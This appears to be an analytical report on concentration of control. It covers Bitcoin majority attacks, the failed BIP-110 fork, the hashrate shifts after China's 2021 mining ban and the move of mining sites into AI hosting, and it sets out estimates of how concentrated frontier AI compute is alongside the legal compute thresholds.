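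Foundry, the largest pool, let its customers decide how it would signal. Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin Mining Giant Foundry Asks Miners To Vote on BIP-110 Soft Fork* reports that each account's vote counted in proportion to its average hashrate over ten days in July. Foundry would signal "Yes" in all of its blocks if "Yes" votes passed 51 percent, and "No" in all of them otherwise. Accounts that didn't answer counted as "No". Foundry's *BIP-110*, a page for voters, linked to arguments from both sides.

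This gave machine owners a say that pools rarely offer, but the design also concentrated their votes. Bitcoin Magazine put Foundry at about a third of the network's hashrate, so customers with just over half of Foundry's share, or roughly 17 percent of the network, could have decided what the whole third signaled. The default also makes the result hard to interpret, since a large "No" could reflect opposition or unread messages.

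The "Yes" votes never reached the threshold. The Defiant's *BIP-110 Bitcoin Fork Stalls at Two Blocks as Its Only Miner Quits* reports that support peaked at 51 of 2,016 blocks, or 2.53 percent, and that all 51 came from the small pool Ocean. Foundry kept voting "No".

The chain split on August 8. *BIP-110 monitoring stream* (b10c, 2026) recorded the first block without the signal at 19:36 UTC and, to many people's surprise, a competing block with the signal at 20:12. The breakaway branch gained a second block at 21:49, when the main chain was five blocks ahead. The Defiant traces both of the branch's blocks to a group called Roughnecks, which soon gave up. Lopp writes that the group returned, mined two more and then quit for good.

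The difficulty adjustment left the breakaway chain with almost no chance. The chain had inherited a puzzle whose difficulty was set for the whole network, and its miners had to find about 2,000 more blocks before the puzzle became easier. At two blocks a day, that would take 2.8 years. Atack (2026), in *BIP 110*, proposed marking the proposal as closed. When one user objected, the developer Anthony Towns replied that at less than one block every four weeks, the adjustment was about 150 years away.

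About 12 percent of reachable nodes (3,125 of 27,046) were stuck on the dead branch in one count on August 10. Nodes can refuse the miners' blocks, but they can't make anyone else value the chain they're left with. Lopp, who had opposed BIP-110 from the start, thinks it failed because no important exchange, wallet or other company supported it. Bitcoin's price didn't visibly react.

The split also tested whether pool members notice what their operator does. For about 18 hours, Ocean's default setting sent members' machines to the breakaway chain while the members believed they were mining ordinary bitcoins. Ocean promised them about 0.3 bitcoins in compensation, which corresponds to less than 0.1 percent of the network's hashrate over that time. The incident was tiny, but members can't leave in protest during an attack they haven't noticed, and the first Ethereum Classic attack of 2020 lasted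 less than 18 hours. One Ocean miner who didn't signal found a block on the main chain during the split. Ocean lets members build their own templates, which would have made this possible despite the pool's default.

### Longer waits

Exchanges can protect themselves without anyone else's agreement by requiring more confirmations. Kraken paused Monero deposits because of Qubic, then resumed them with a requirement of 720 confirmations, which takes about a day. The reorganization of September 2025 replaced 18 blocks, far fewer than the 720 needed to reverse a payment that Kraken had credited. An attacker with 35 percent of the hashrate would have less than one chance in a trillion trillion of reversing 720 blocks.

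The same policy of waiting for confirmations did less for Bitcoin Gold, whose attackers replaced a few more blocks than Binance required. A longer wait makes an attack by a majority more expensive but cannot prevent it. The wait of several days suggested for Ethereum Classic would have protected exchanges mainly by making deposits too slow to be worthwhile.

### Checkpoints and depth limits

A checkpoint is a block that the software treats as permanent, so nodes reject any chain that lacks it. Developers can write checkpoints into new releases, or nodes can create them automatically. In November 2018, when a rival camp threatened to attack Bitcoin Cash with its hashrate, the currency's main software began to treat any block with ten more on top of it as permanent.

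Six months later, BTC.top and BTC.com replaced only two blocks, so they didn't reach this limit. The limit protects old payments from being rewritten but doesn't stop a majority from censoring new ones.

Depth limits also create a new way to attack. An attacker can publish a secret chain just as the public chain reaches the limit. Nodes that haven't yet received the latest public block will switch to the attacker's chain, while nodes that have will reject it. Both groups are following their rules, and no amount of further mining will reunite them. Somebody then has to tell the operators which chain to choose. A node that was offline at the time can't determine this on its own either.

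Ethereum Classic adopted a softer version in October 2020, after the three attacks that summer. Its nodes still allowed deep reorganizations but required more work from a chain that arrived late, up to about 31 times as much for the longest reorganizations. No successful double spend on Ethereum Classic has become publicly known since then. The rule may be part of the reason, but the currency also gained a great deal of hashrate in 2022, when Ethereum stopped using proof-of-work and some of its miners switched to Ethereum Classic.

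### Changing the puzzle

Gordon Mohr argued in a 2014 comment on Felten's post that users might never need to change the hash function, because the credible threat of making every ASIC worthless could deter abuse. But that threat's credibility depends on Bitcoin's ability to make the change, and Felten doubted that it could do so quickly.

The small currency Decred has changed its hash function in an orderly way. Unlike Bitcoin, it lets holders lock up coins to vote on the rules, and in 2023 they voted to switch to BLAKE3, which made the existing ASICs useless. Bison Explorer lists 25,398 votes for the change, 135 against and 14,068 abstentions. The ASIC owners had no veto because votes came from coins, not hashrate.

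The supporters of BIP-110 made the threat against Bitcoin and then carried it out. A group led by Luke Dashjr, who wrote the first draft of BIP-110, planned to replace Bitcoin's hash function with BLAKE2b on September 1, 2026. No exchange or wallet had announced support by that day, according to *비트코인 채굴 알고리즘 9월1일 BLAKE2b로 교체…BIP-110 실패 후 두번째 반란* (채, 2026), but the group went ahead. In *Draft BIP*, Dashjr describes the miners' refusal to signal as an attempted "hostile hard fork". By that description, the new chain would be the real Bitcoin.

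Bitcoin's miners carried on as before. A new proof-of-work puzzle would make their machines worthless only if the people who buy and accept bitcoins moved to the new chain, and a group with that much support could probably have won the original dispute. Mohr's threat is more believable against a thief, whom nearly everyone would want to punish, than against a majority on one side of a political argument.

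Changing the puzzle can also fail for a technical reason. Bitcoin Gold changed its puzzle after the thefts of 2018, but the new one ran on graphics chips, which have many owners and many other uses.

### The law

No conviction for a majority attack on any currency is publicly known. After the first attack on Ethereum Classic in 2019, the exchange Gate.io announced that the attacker had returned about $100,000 of what the exchange had lost, and nobody learned why. After the attacks of 2020, ETC Labs hired a law firm and a cryptocurrency-tracing company to pursue whoever was responsible, but no arrest in that case is publicly known.

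Prosecutors have struggled with related conduct even when they knew who was involved. In 2024 the United States charged two brothers with fraud for taking about $25 million from automated traders on Ethereum by manipulating how the network assembles blocks. The defense argued that the brothers had only used the system as it was built, and the trial ended in November 2025 with a hung jury. A majority attacker who deposits coins at an exchange and then takes them back has a weaker defense, because the exchange can show that the attacker broke an ordinary promise to pay.

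The law probably deters operators who can be identified more than those who can't. CEX.IO was a registered company with a London address, and Foundry has an office in Rochester, New York, and relationship managers who answer voters' questions. An anonymous NiceHash customer can disappear after a theft. The known thefts fit this pattern, since those with a known source of hashrate used rented machines. But nobody has said that the law deterred them, and fear of losing customers could explain the same pattern.

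### Does restraint prove anything?

A skeptic can say that these checks were never needed because no attack would have been profitable. Felten made a similar point in 2014, agreeing that Bitcoin had worked so far, but he did not think this was a firm enough foundation for a currency.

The skeptic is mostly right about GHash.IO, which was known as a majority miner but perhaps never had a usable majority. The pool was near 51 percent of the network's hash rate for only a short time, and an attack with so thin a majority could easily have taken two days. During the attack, everyone watching the pool would have seen its share of public blocks collapse.

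The pool could have tried the milder abuses that Eyal and Sirer described, but Mohr observed that these would leave evidence in the chain and that nobody had found any. Felten accepted this but added that a pool can also make private threats, which leave no such evidence.

The better evidence comes from Bitcoin's large pools, which left the much smaller Bitcoin Cash network alone. In February 2020, a large pool could have outpaced that network for two hours by giving up roughly $90,000 of Bitcoin revenue, and it would have recovered most of that from the blocks on its secret chain. A theft of $1 million would have been very profitable, and the machines could have gone back to mining Bitcoin right afterward, but no such theft is known. The stock cost can't explain this, so the remaining explanations are reputation, members and the law, or the ten-block limit, which would have protected any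 exchange that waited slightly more than ten blocks.

Another commenter on Felten's post thought that a majority coalition could profit even from a crash by selling its bitcoins, attacking, publicly breaking up, and then buying the coins back cheaply. Nobody is known to have done this to Bitcoin. The plan requires many pool members or several companies to keep a very valuable secret, and anyone who connects to a pool can see the jobs it sends out.

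The known cases of unused majorities are also skewed toward the harmless ones. Mohr pointed out that a miner with real control could hide it by splitting its machines among several pool names. GHash.IO put its name on its blocks, so the public could react before it reached 60 percent. When AntPool and its presumed proxies reached about 40 percent under several names in 2023, the price did not fall, miners did not leave en masse, and there was no meeting like the one in London.

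## What happened when states and markets moved the machines

In May 2021, about 44 percent of Bitcoin's hashrate was in China. The government banned mining, and in July the pools reported none there. In late 2025, the price of bitcoin fell, and mining companies, some of which already leased power to AI firms, began moving further into that business. These episodes show how quickly hashrate can leave and whether it comes back, and they raise the question of who could have used the idle machines in the meantime.

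### Where the miners were

China's share of Bitcoin mining had already fallen before the ban, from 75.5 percent in September 2019 to 46 percent in April 2021, according to *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021). *The Great Mining Migration* (DSHR's Blog, 2021) puts China's hash rate in May 2021 at 70.9 exahashes (quintillions of hashes) per second. Many Chinese miners were used to moving their machines. During the rainy season of 2020, owners took them to Sichuan for cheap hydropower, and the province's share of the country's mining rose from 14.9 to 61.1 percent while Xinjiang's fell from 55.1 to 9.6 percent.

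These figures come from pools, because the ledger doesn't record where blocks were mined. A pool can see the internet address of every mining site that connects to it. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*, cooperating pools add up their hashrate by country and send Cambridge only the totals. Four pools have taken part, together accounting for 32 to 38 percent of the network's hashrate, and Cambridge assumes that the rest is distributed across countries in the same way. Most of the sample came from pools formerly headquartered in China, so the 2019 figure may be too high.

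Miners can also hide their location by connecting through a virtual private network (VPN) or a proxy server in another country. Germany and Ireland together appeared to have 9 percent of the world's hashrate in August 2021, although Cambridge knew of no significant mining in either. Miners normally prefer a nearby server because a distant one delays their blocks and makes them more likely to become orphans, but the ban gave Chinese miners a good reason to accept the delay.

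### The fall and the recovery

*Geographic shift* (Rauchs 2021) reports that the network's hashrate fell by 38 percent in June 2021. DSHR's Blog reports a fall of more than half from the peak. Comparing peaks with troughs exaggerates such changes, because luck alone can shift a day's estimated hashrate by about 10 percent.

The hashrate fell to a low of 57.5 EH/s on June 27, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). By December 21 it had recovered to 193.6 EH/s, almost its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it set a new record of 248.1 EH/s. Mining difficulty took 253 days to regain its earlier record, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026).

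The table shows Cambridge's estimates of each country's share. A dash means that the sources give no figure.

| Country | September 2019 | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5% | 46% | 0% reported | 21.1% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | – | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% |
| Canada | – | – | 9.6% | 6.5% |

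Some of the American growth came from machines shipped out of China, but hashrate in the US had already risen from 15.7 to 26.2 EH/s in the first half of 2021. Kazakhstan turned out to be a risky destination. Its hashrate peaked at 27.3 EH/s in October, before power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown forced miners to stop. The government also raised taxes on mining and began to pursue unregistered miners.

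### The miners who stayed

Pools reported no hashrate from China in July and August 2021, then 30.5 EH/s in September, or 22.3 percent of the network. Cambridge doubted that anyone could have built that many hidden sites in a month. It thought many Chinese miners had more likely kept running behind foreign proxies, then switched to local ones as they grew more confident.

Cambridge's numbers support this explanation. By its figures, the whole network grew by about 16 EH/s between August and September, from 121 to 137. If China's reported hashrate rose by 30, the total reported from other countries must have fallen by about 14. We would expect this if miners who had seemed to be abroad reappeared in China.

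Even so, the ban shut down most Chinese mining at first. The network's hashrate fell 38 percent from May's level, or about 61 EH/s. If all of that was Chinese, only about 10 of China's 71 EH/s kept running. Some of the network's recovery in July and August may therefore have occurred inside China.

Cambridge has not updated its map since January 2022. Hashrate Index estimated that China was back in third place with 14 percent at the end of October 2025, according to a Reuters story carried by GulfBase (2025). The chip maker Canaan's rising sales in China are further evidence of a revival.

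Estimates of the United States' share of mining vary more widely. In the 2024 survey by Cambridge Judge Business School, 75.4 percent of the reported activity was American, but the report also cites an estimate of 36 percent. The surveyed companies had 48 percent of the network's hashrate, so their American machines alone provided about 36 percent of the total. The lower estimate would leave almost no American mining outside the survey, so it is probably too low.

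### Comparing Bitcoin with Ethereum

China's ban also applied to Ethereum, which still used proof-of-work in 2021 but whose miners mostly ran graphics chips rather than ASICs. *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (Ju, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to test whether a network stays decentralized more easily when its participants can quickly move or replace the resources they need to take part. An ASIC owner has to ship the machines abroad, while someone who mines with graphics chips can sell them for other uses or rent similar ones from a cloud company.

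Ju and colleagues measured how evenly miners shared each day's blocks with Shannon entropy. If $p_x$ is miner $x$'s share of the blocks, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_x p_x \log_2 p_x$$

By this measure, a network with entropy $H$ is as decentralized as one with $2^H$ miners of equal size. Ju and colleagues then subtracted the change in Ethereum's entropy from the change in Bitcoin's, to remove the effects of anything that affected both currencies equally. After the ban, Bitcoin's entropy fell by 0.21 bits relative to Ethereum's, from a starting value of 3.69. That is like going from 13 equal miners to 11. The effect lasted more than six months.

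The "miners" in this calculation are mostly pools, since the data record who received the block rewards. Concentration by country fell. The HHI calculated from the shares that Cambridge published was a little over 2,500 for April 2021 and a little over 2,100 for January 2022. The ban therefore spread the machines over more countries while blocks became more concentrated among pools.

The study's main weakness is that the ban hit Bitcoin much harder. Bitcoin lost 51 percent of its hashrate from peak to trough and Ethereum 26 percent. Ju and colleagues tried to correct for this by adding each currency's loss to their regression, and the estimated effect barely changed, from −0.209 to −0.201 bits. But with only two currencies, the added variable contains no new information, because it is a fixed combination of variables the regression already had. The two estimates describe the same result,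 as we can check by adding the coefficient on the loss, −0.032, multiplied by the difference between the two losses:

$$-0.201 + 0.253 \times (-0.032) = -0.209$$

The comparison therefore cannot show whether Bitcoin suffered more because ASICs are hard to move or because more of its machines were in China. Ju and colleagues also assume that about 75 percent of Bitcoin's hashrate was in China just before the 2021 ban, but that is Cambridge's figure for 2019.

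The study's other two shocks involved proof-of-stake. In November 2022, the German hosting company Hetzner shut down servers that handled about a fifth of the coins locked up on Solana. Their operators could move to other servers without shipping anything, and Solana's entropy recovered in about 49 days. This fits the hypothesis, but the shock was also smaller than China's ban. Ethereum's switch to proof-of-stake in September 2022 added about 680 participants and raised its entropy by 1.27 bits. Most of the newcomers were small, and the number of participants needed to produce half of the blocks rose only from about three to four.

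Ju and colleagues did not study the shift of mining sites to AI, and their method would not easily work for it. The ban had a starting date and a comparison group, but the shift to AI has been gradual and coincided with a large fall in bitcoin's price.

### Mining sites switch to AI

Bitcoin's difficulty peaked at 155.97 trillion on October 29, 2025, and fell about 20 percent to 124.93 trillion by mid-June 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026) reports that hashrate fell from above 1,000 EH/s in late 2025 to about 868 EH/s in late July. Difficulty then recovered to 148.36 trillion in October. BTC Mining Markets lists it at 145.09 trillion on November 27, about 7 percent below the record.

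AI was only one cause, and perhaps not the main one. A block's new coins were worth about $375,000 at bitcoin's peak of around $120,000 in October 2025, but $197,000 at the end of July 2026. Miners' energy costs were also rising. Bloomberg's *Crypto Rout Squeezes Bitcoin Miners as AI Pivot Gains Urgency* (2025) reported in December 2025 that mining income no longer covered total costs, including overhead and financing, for most of the listed miners that one data provider tracked.

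The companies' decisions are better evidence of the shift to AI. Core Scientific plans to stop mining for itself by December 31, 2026. It had already agreed to provide about 500 megawatts of capacity to CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, for an expected $8.7 billion over 12 years. Keel Infrastructure stopped mining at its American sites in the second quarter and continues in Québec, where it needs regulatory approval to convert a site. TeraWulf has signed AI contracts worth billions of dollars, and Hut 8's total $26.6 billion.

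If Core Scientific's 500 megawatts run continuously, the contract pays about $165 per megawatt-hour. At the bitcoin price and difficulty of November 27, 2026, a good recent mining machine earned about $73 per megawatt-hour. A machine with the industry's mid-2024 average efficiency earned about $39, less than the $45 that the median surveyed company paid for power.

AI companies want mining sites mainly for their grid connections and power contracts, since new ones can take years to get. They can also use the land and, after refitting, some of the buildings, but they have to replace most of the rest. Cambridge Judge Business School notes that AI chips need liquid cooling, fast networks and backup systems that keep them running without interruption, while miners can switch off when power is scarce. It cites estimates that an AI data center costs about $9 million per megawatt before the customer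 adds its chips. A Bitcoin mine costs at most $1.2 million per megawatt, machines included.

The ASICs can't do AI work. Their owners can move them to cheaper power, sell them, or store them until mining pays again. Difficulty rose by 19 percent between June and October 2026, so a lot of hashrate came back, either because owners restarted idle machines or installed new ones. Ju and colleagues discuss an argument by Garratt and van Oordt that this inflexibility protects a currency when mining income falls, because the machines have no other use. If Bitcoin miners used graphics chips, many of those chips might have moved permanently to AI work.

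### What idle machines do to the cost of a majority

At the late-November price, miners earned about $188,000 per block. The cheapest attack in Budish's base case has a flow cost equal to the payments for 20 blocks, so that cost would have been about $3.8 million, down from $5 million at $250,000 per block.

The stock cost falls faster because a machine's value depends on what it earns after electricity. In late November 2026, a petahash per second earned about $26 a day. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for it costs about $14 on the newest machines and $36 on S19 Pros. At that rate, owners of the newest machines still have income to lose if an attack destroys the currency, but owners of S19 Pros have none unless the currency's price recovers.

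An attacker could therefore buy old machines cheaply and lose little if they became worthless. The first problem would be finding enough of them for sale. The fall in difficulty between October 2025 and June 2026 corresponds to about 222 EH/s. If the fall came entirely from machines going idle and one attacker had bought them all, it would have had 20 percent of the combined hashrate. To reach a majority, it would also have needed control of 38 percent of the machines still running. The real number of idle machines may be larger, because new machines have replaced some old ones.

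Power would be an even bigger problem. If those idle machines were S19 Pros, running them all at once would take about 6.7 gigawatts, nearly the combined capacity of all 49 companies in the Cambridge survey in mid-2024. AI companies are competing for this kind of capacity. The shift to AI makes old mining machines cheaper for an attacker but places to run them harder to find.

Companies that leave mining also lose their stake in the currency. Core Scientific held only 32 bitcoins at the end of September 2026. A company selling its last machines has much less reason to ask what the buyer wants them for than one that plans to keep mining.

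### What a government can do with the machines on its territory

If Cambridge's figures are roughly right, well over half of Bitcoin's hashrate was in China in 2019. In 2021 the government shut the miners down, citing financial stability and energy conservation, though it could have tried to seize the machines or give orders to the pool operators. Nobody has carried out a majority attack on Bitcoin, so no state has used the machines on its territory for one. Smaller currencies have been attacked this way. No state is publicly known to have been responsible, but most of the attackers remain unidentified.

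The ban created a second opportunity, because on the worst days of June 2021 the stopped machines could compute about as many hashes as those still running. Anyone who had controlled all the stopped machines, and had somewhere to plug them in, could have come close to a majority. But the machines belonged to many owners, and a government that wanted to use them would have had to collect them before the owners shipped them abroad or hid them.

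Large mines are easy to find because they use so much power, but small ones can be scattered and connected to power sources off the grid. China was still closing mines more than four years after the ban. In December 2025, miners in Xinjiang were taking as much as 100 EH/s offline under government scrutiny, according to *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang* (Harper, 2025). *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (TheEnergyMag, 2025) put the effect at only about 20 EH/s, based on the hashrate that individual pools reported.

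The smaller figure is more plausible. Getting 100 EH/s from 1.3 gigawatts requires machines that use only 13 joules per terahash, so nearly all of the hidden miners' machines would have had to be among the newest on the market. If China had 14 percent of the network at the time, or roughly 150 EH/s, then by the smaller figure the closures removed about an eighth of China's mining.

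## How concentrated frontier AI compute is, and what legal thresholds count

Every Bitcoin block carries some evidence of who found it, so anyone can count the pools' shares. AI compute has no comparable public record. The best public estimates come from the research group Epoch AI, which works from company accounts, satellite images and power permits. Its *AI Chip Sales* measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a set of chips in peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic. A Google TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The unit is rough because real speed depends on more than peak speed.

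The answer to how concentrated AI compute is depends heavily on the layer.

| Layer | Date | Largest share | Wider group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the most advanced chips of all kinds | Early 2026 | TSMC, nearly 90% | – |
| Designing AI chips | Late 2025 | Nvidia, 65.5% | Nvidia and Google, 87% |
| Owning AI chips | End of 2025 | Google, about 25% | Five American companies, 71% |
| Using AI chips | End of 2025 | OpenAI, 10–15% | Five laboratories, about 38–51% |
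| Hosting AI supercomputers | Early 2025 | United States, about 75% | With China, about 90% |

### From chip factories to laboratories

The TSMC figure is the least reliable. It comes from International Business Times Australia and covers all leading-edge chips, including those in phones. TSMC's share of AI chips alone is probably higher, because it manufactures for Nvidia, AMD and Google's chip partner Broadcom. The main exception is Huawei, which uses the Chinese foundry SMIC for its high-volume AI chips, according to SemiAnalysis.

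Voronoi ranks chip designers by the computing capacity they shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents, Google 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000. If TSMC made all of these chips except Huawei's, it produced about 97 percent of the total capacity. The designers' shares give an HHI of about 4,800, well below the roughly 6,950 for makers of Bitcoin mining machines.

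Huawei is unlikely to catch up soon. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

Ownership is more spread out. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google holds the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world's total. Epoch AI calculates that the five largest American owners (Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together hold 71 percent, up from 63 percent in early 2024. If none of the other four is larger than Google, the five contribute between about 1,150 and 1,700 to the HHI, depending on how the other four's 46 percent is divided. The many smaller owners add little. Three or four owners together would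 hold a majority, about the same number as the two or three pool operators who could together control most of Bitcoin's hashrate.

The companies that train the best-known models often own very little hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what five laboratories had at the end of 2025:

| Laboratory | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
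|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians for the five laboratories add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by then, but new chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the number in operation at 16 million if installation takes three months and 12 million if it takes six. The laboratories therefore had 38 percent of the total in the first case and 51 percent in the second. Epoch AI concluded in May that they probably had less than half, but the later estimates make that conclusion less certain.

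Much of the remaining compute runs other systems, such as Instagram's recommendations. But the laboratories' share may grow quickly. In 2025, OpenAI's compute quadrupled while the world's tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20 percent of the world's compute, and theirs kept quadrupling each year while the world's tripled, they would have about 80 percent within five years. Epoch AI calls this a naïve illustration, and the two companies would probably run into limits on money and chip production before then.

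Estimates of each country's share differ mainly because they measure different things. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put about 75 percent of AI supercomputer performance in the United States and 15 percent in China. In Epoch AI's ownership data, Chinese companies together hold just over 5 percent of all capacity, less than any one of the top American owners holds. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Adding both brings China's access to about an eighth of the world total, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*.

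### Counting chips from the outside

Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia sells from the company's AI compute revenue, which was $111 billion between February and October 2025. It splits revenue among chip models using what Nvidia tells investors, then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price.

Nvidia's chief executive later said the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding sales to China. Epoch AI's model had estimated 4.3 million, about 8 percent too high, and 2.54 million, about 15 percent too low. Most of the model's uncertainty intervals for chip sales are wider than these errors, with the upper end about twice the lower. Its estimates are least certain for Amazon, which uses its own chips and says little about how many it has.

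For data centers, analysts look for cooling equipment in satellite images. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the size of the cooling system indicates how much power the computers need:

$$\text{computer power} = \frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

The overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building listed a water flow that corresponds to about 212 megawatts. Mistaking the type of cooling can cause large errors, as it did at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, where the analysts got an implausible 1.5 gigawatts. The estimated power of a site is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

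Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first, with 1,037 megawatts in November. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has 824. These estimates are uncertain enough that the order could easily be different.

Data centers differ in how much computing they get from each megawatt. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia, and uses signs such as blurred fan blades to judge which buildings are running. The site has 170 megawatts, or 18 percent of the power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But its chips equal only about 81,000 H100s, or 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Colossus 2 therefore has around 1.16 million H100-equivalents and gets about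 two and a half times as much computing from each megawatt.

Even Colossus 2 holds a small part of the world's AI compute. It would have been 6 percent of all chips sold by the end of 2025, and the total has grown a lot since then. No site has stayed the largest for long. Epoch AI found that the largest site's computing capacity had doubled every seven months since August 2024, and that Google, SpaceXAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta sites had each been the largest at some point.

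Satellites cannot show who is using the machines. OpenAI has disclosed its total power, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so the range of estimates for it is fairly narrow. The range for Google DeepMind is wide because Google doesn't publish how it divides its chips among the laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products. The data center database also covers only about 46 percent of the world's working AI compute, though the true share could be anywhere from 30 to 79 percent.

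### What the laws count

Lawmakers mostly regulate training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Unlike capacity, which is the number of operations hardware can perform per second, this total grows with running time, so a small data center can reach any total if it runs for long enough.

The European Union's AI Act sets the lowest threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, whatever the developer's revenue. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, then test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can change the threshold.

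California's SB 53 sets thresholds for both compute and revenue. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, has some duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents. Heavier duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous year.

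New York's legislature originally passed the RAISE Act with a different test, based on spending more than $100 million on compute. The governor signed it in December 2025 on the condition that it be amended to closely match California's law, including the same $500 million revenue threshold. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also puts its main duties on large frontier developers, and adds a requirement for annual independent audits from 2028.

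These thresholds are all absolute, so a developer's duties don't change if its rivals double their compute or go out of business. The largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI, which is 50 times the European threshold and five times the Californian one.

A rough calculation shows that these thresholds are a poor measure of concentration. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second at its peak. If chips run at a third of that speed during training, all of Colossus 2 could reach 10^26 FLOP in about a day and a half. Horinger, with 7 percent of the capacity, would need about three weeks. Both could produce a model that crosses California's threshold, and the law would treat the two models alike.

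### Merger law and shares

Competition authorities do look at market shares. Under the 2023 merger guidelines, US agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged company more than 30 percent of the market.

Assuming a world total of 16 million H100-equivalents, OpenAI and Anthropic had about 10.9 and 7.4 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025. If they merged, the HHI would rise by 161 points, but the presumption would not apply on compute alone, because their combined share would be only 18 percent and the market's HHI would probably stay well below 1,800. The authorities would more likely examine the market for AI models, where both companies have much larger shares.

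Merger law also applies only when companies combine, so it wouldn't cover a company that reached 40 percent of the world's AI compute by ordering more chips. Antitrust law can punish a dominant company for abusing its position, but being dominant is legal in the United States and the European Union.

No law in either place caps one company's share of AI compute. The closest was a US export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025. Cloud companies that wanted its broadest export permission had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI compute in the United States and a group of close allies, and could put no more than 7 percent in any other single country. American companies also had to keep half of theirs in the United States. These thresholds applied only to where each company put its own machines, so a company could have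 owned all the AI compute in the world and still complied. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it was rescinding the rule.

### Is training compute the right thing to count?

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the general case for regulating AI through compute. It gives four reasons: large data centers are hard to hide, a government can deny someone chips in a way it can't deny ideas, chips and operations can be counted, and few companies make the chips. Concentration at the top of the supply chain therefore makes regulation easier, though the paper also warns that badly designed controls could concentrate power further.

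In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler argue more narrowly that training compute should be a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. They accept that it is an imperfect measure of risk, but it tends to rise with a model's capabilities, a developer can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can check it. They recommend that tests of the model itself then determine what precautions it needs. The European law works roughly like this, since the developer can contest the presumption.

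Sara Hooker called the existing thresholds shortsighted in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. It changes partly because algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that took 10^25 FLOP would take about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP four years later, far below the European threshold.

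Pilz, Heim and Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that better algorithms let smaller developers reach old capabilities, but also let the largest developers get more from the compute they have. The largest developers will therefore usually discover dangerous new capabilities first. This supports using a compute threshold to find the newest risks, but a threshold doesn't help with a capability that is still dangerous once many people can afford it.

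The other main objection concerns compute used after training. Newer models often generate long chains of reasoning before answering, and their answers improve when they use more compute. Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that training thresholds become much less useful if developers get new capabilities this way. California's definition counts compute used for reinforcement learning after the initial training, but not compute used to run the finished model.

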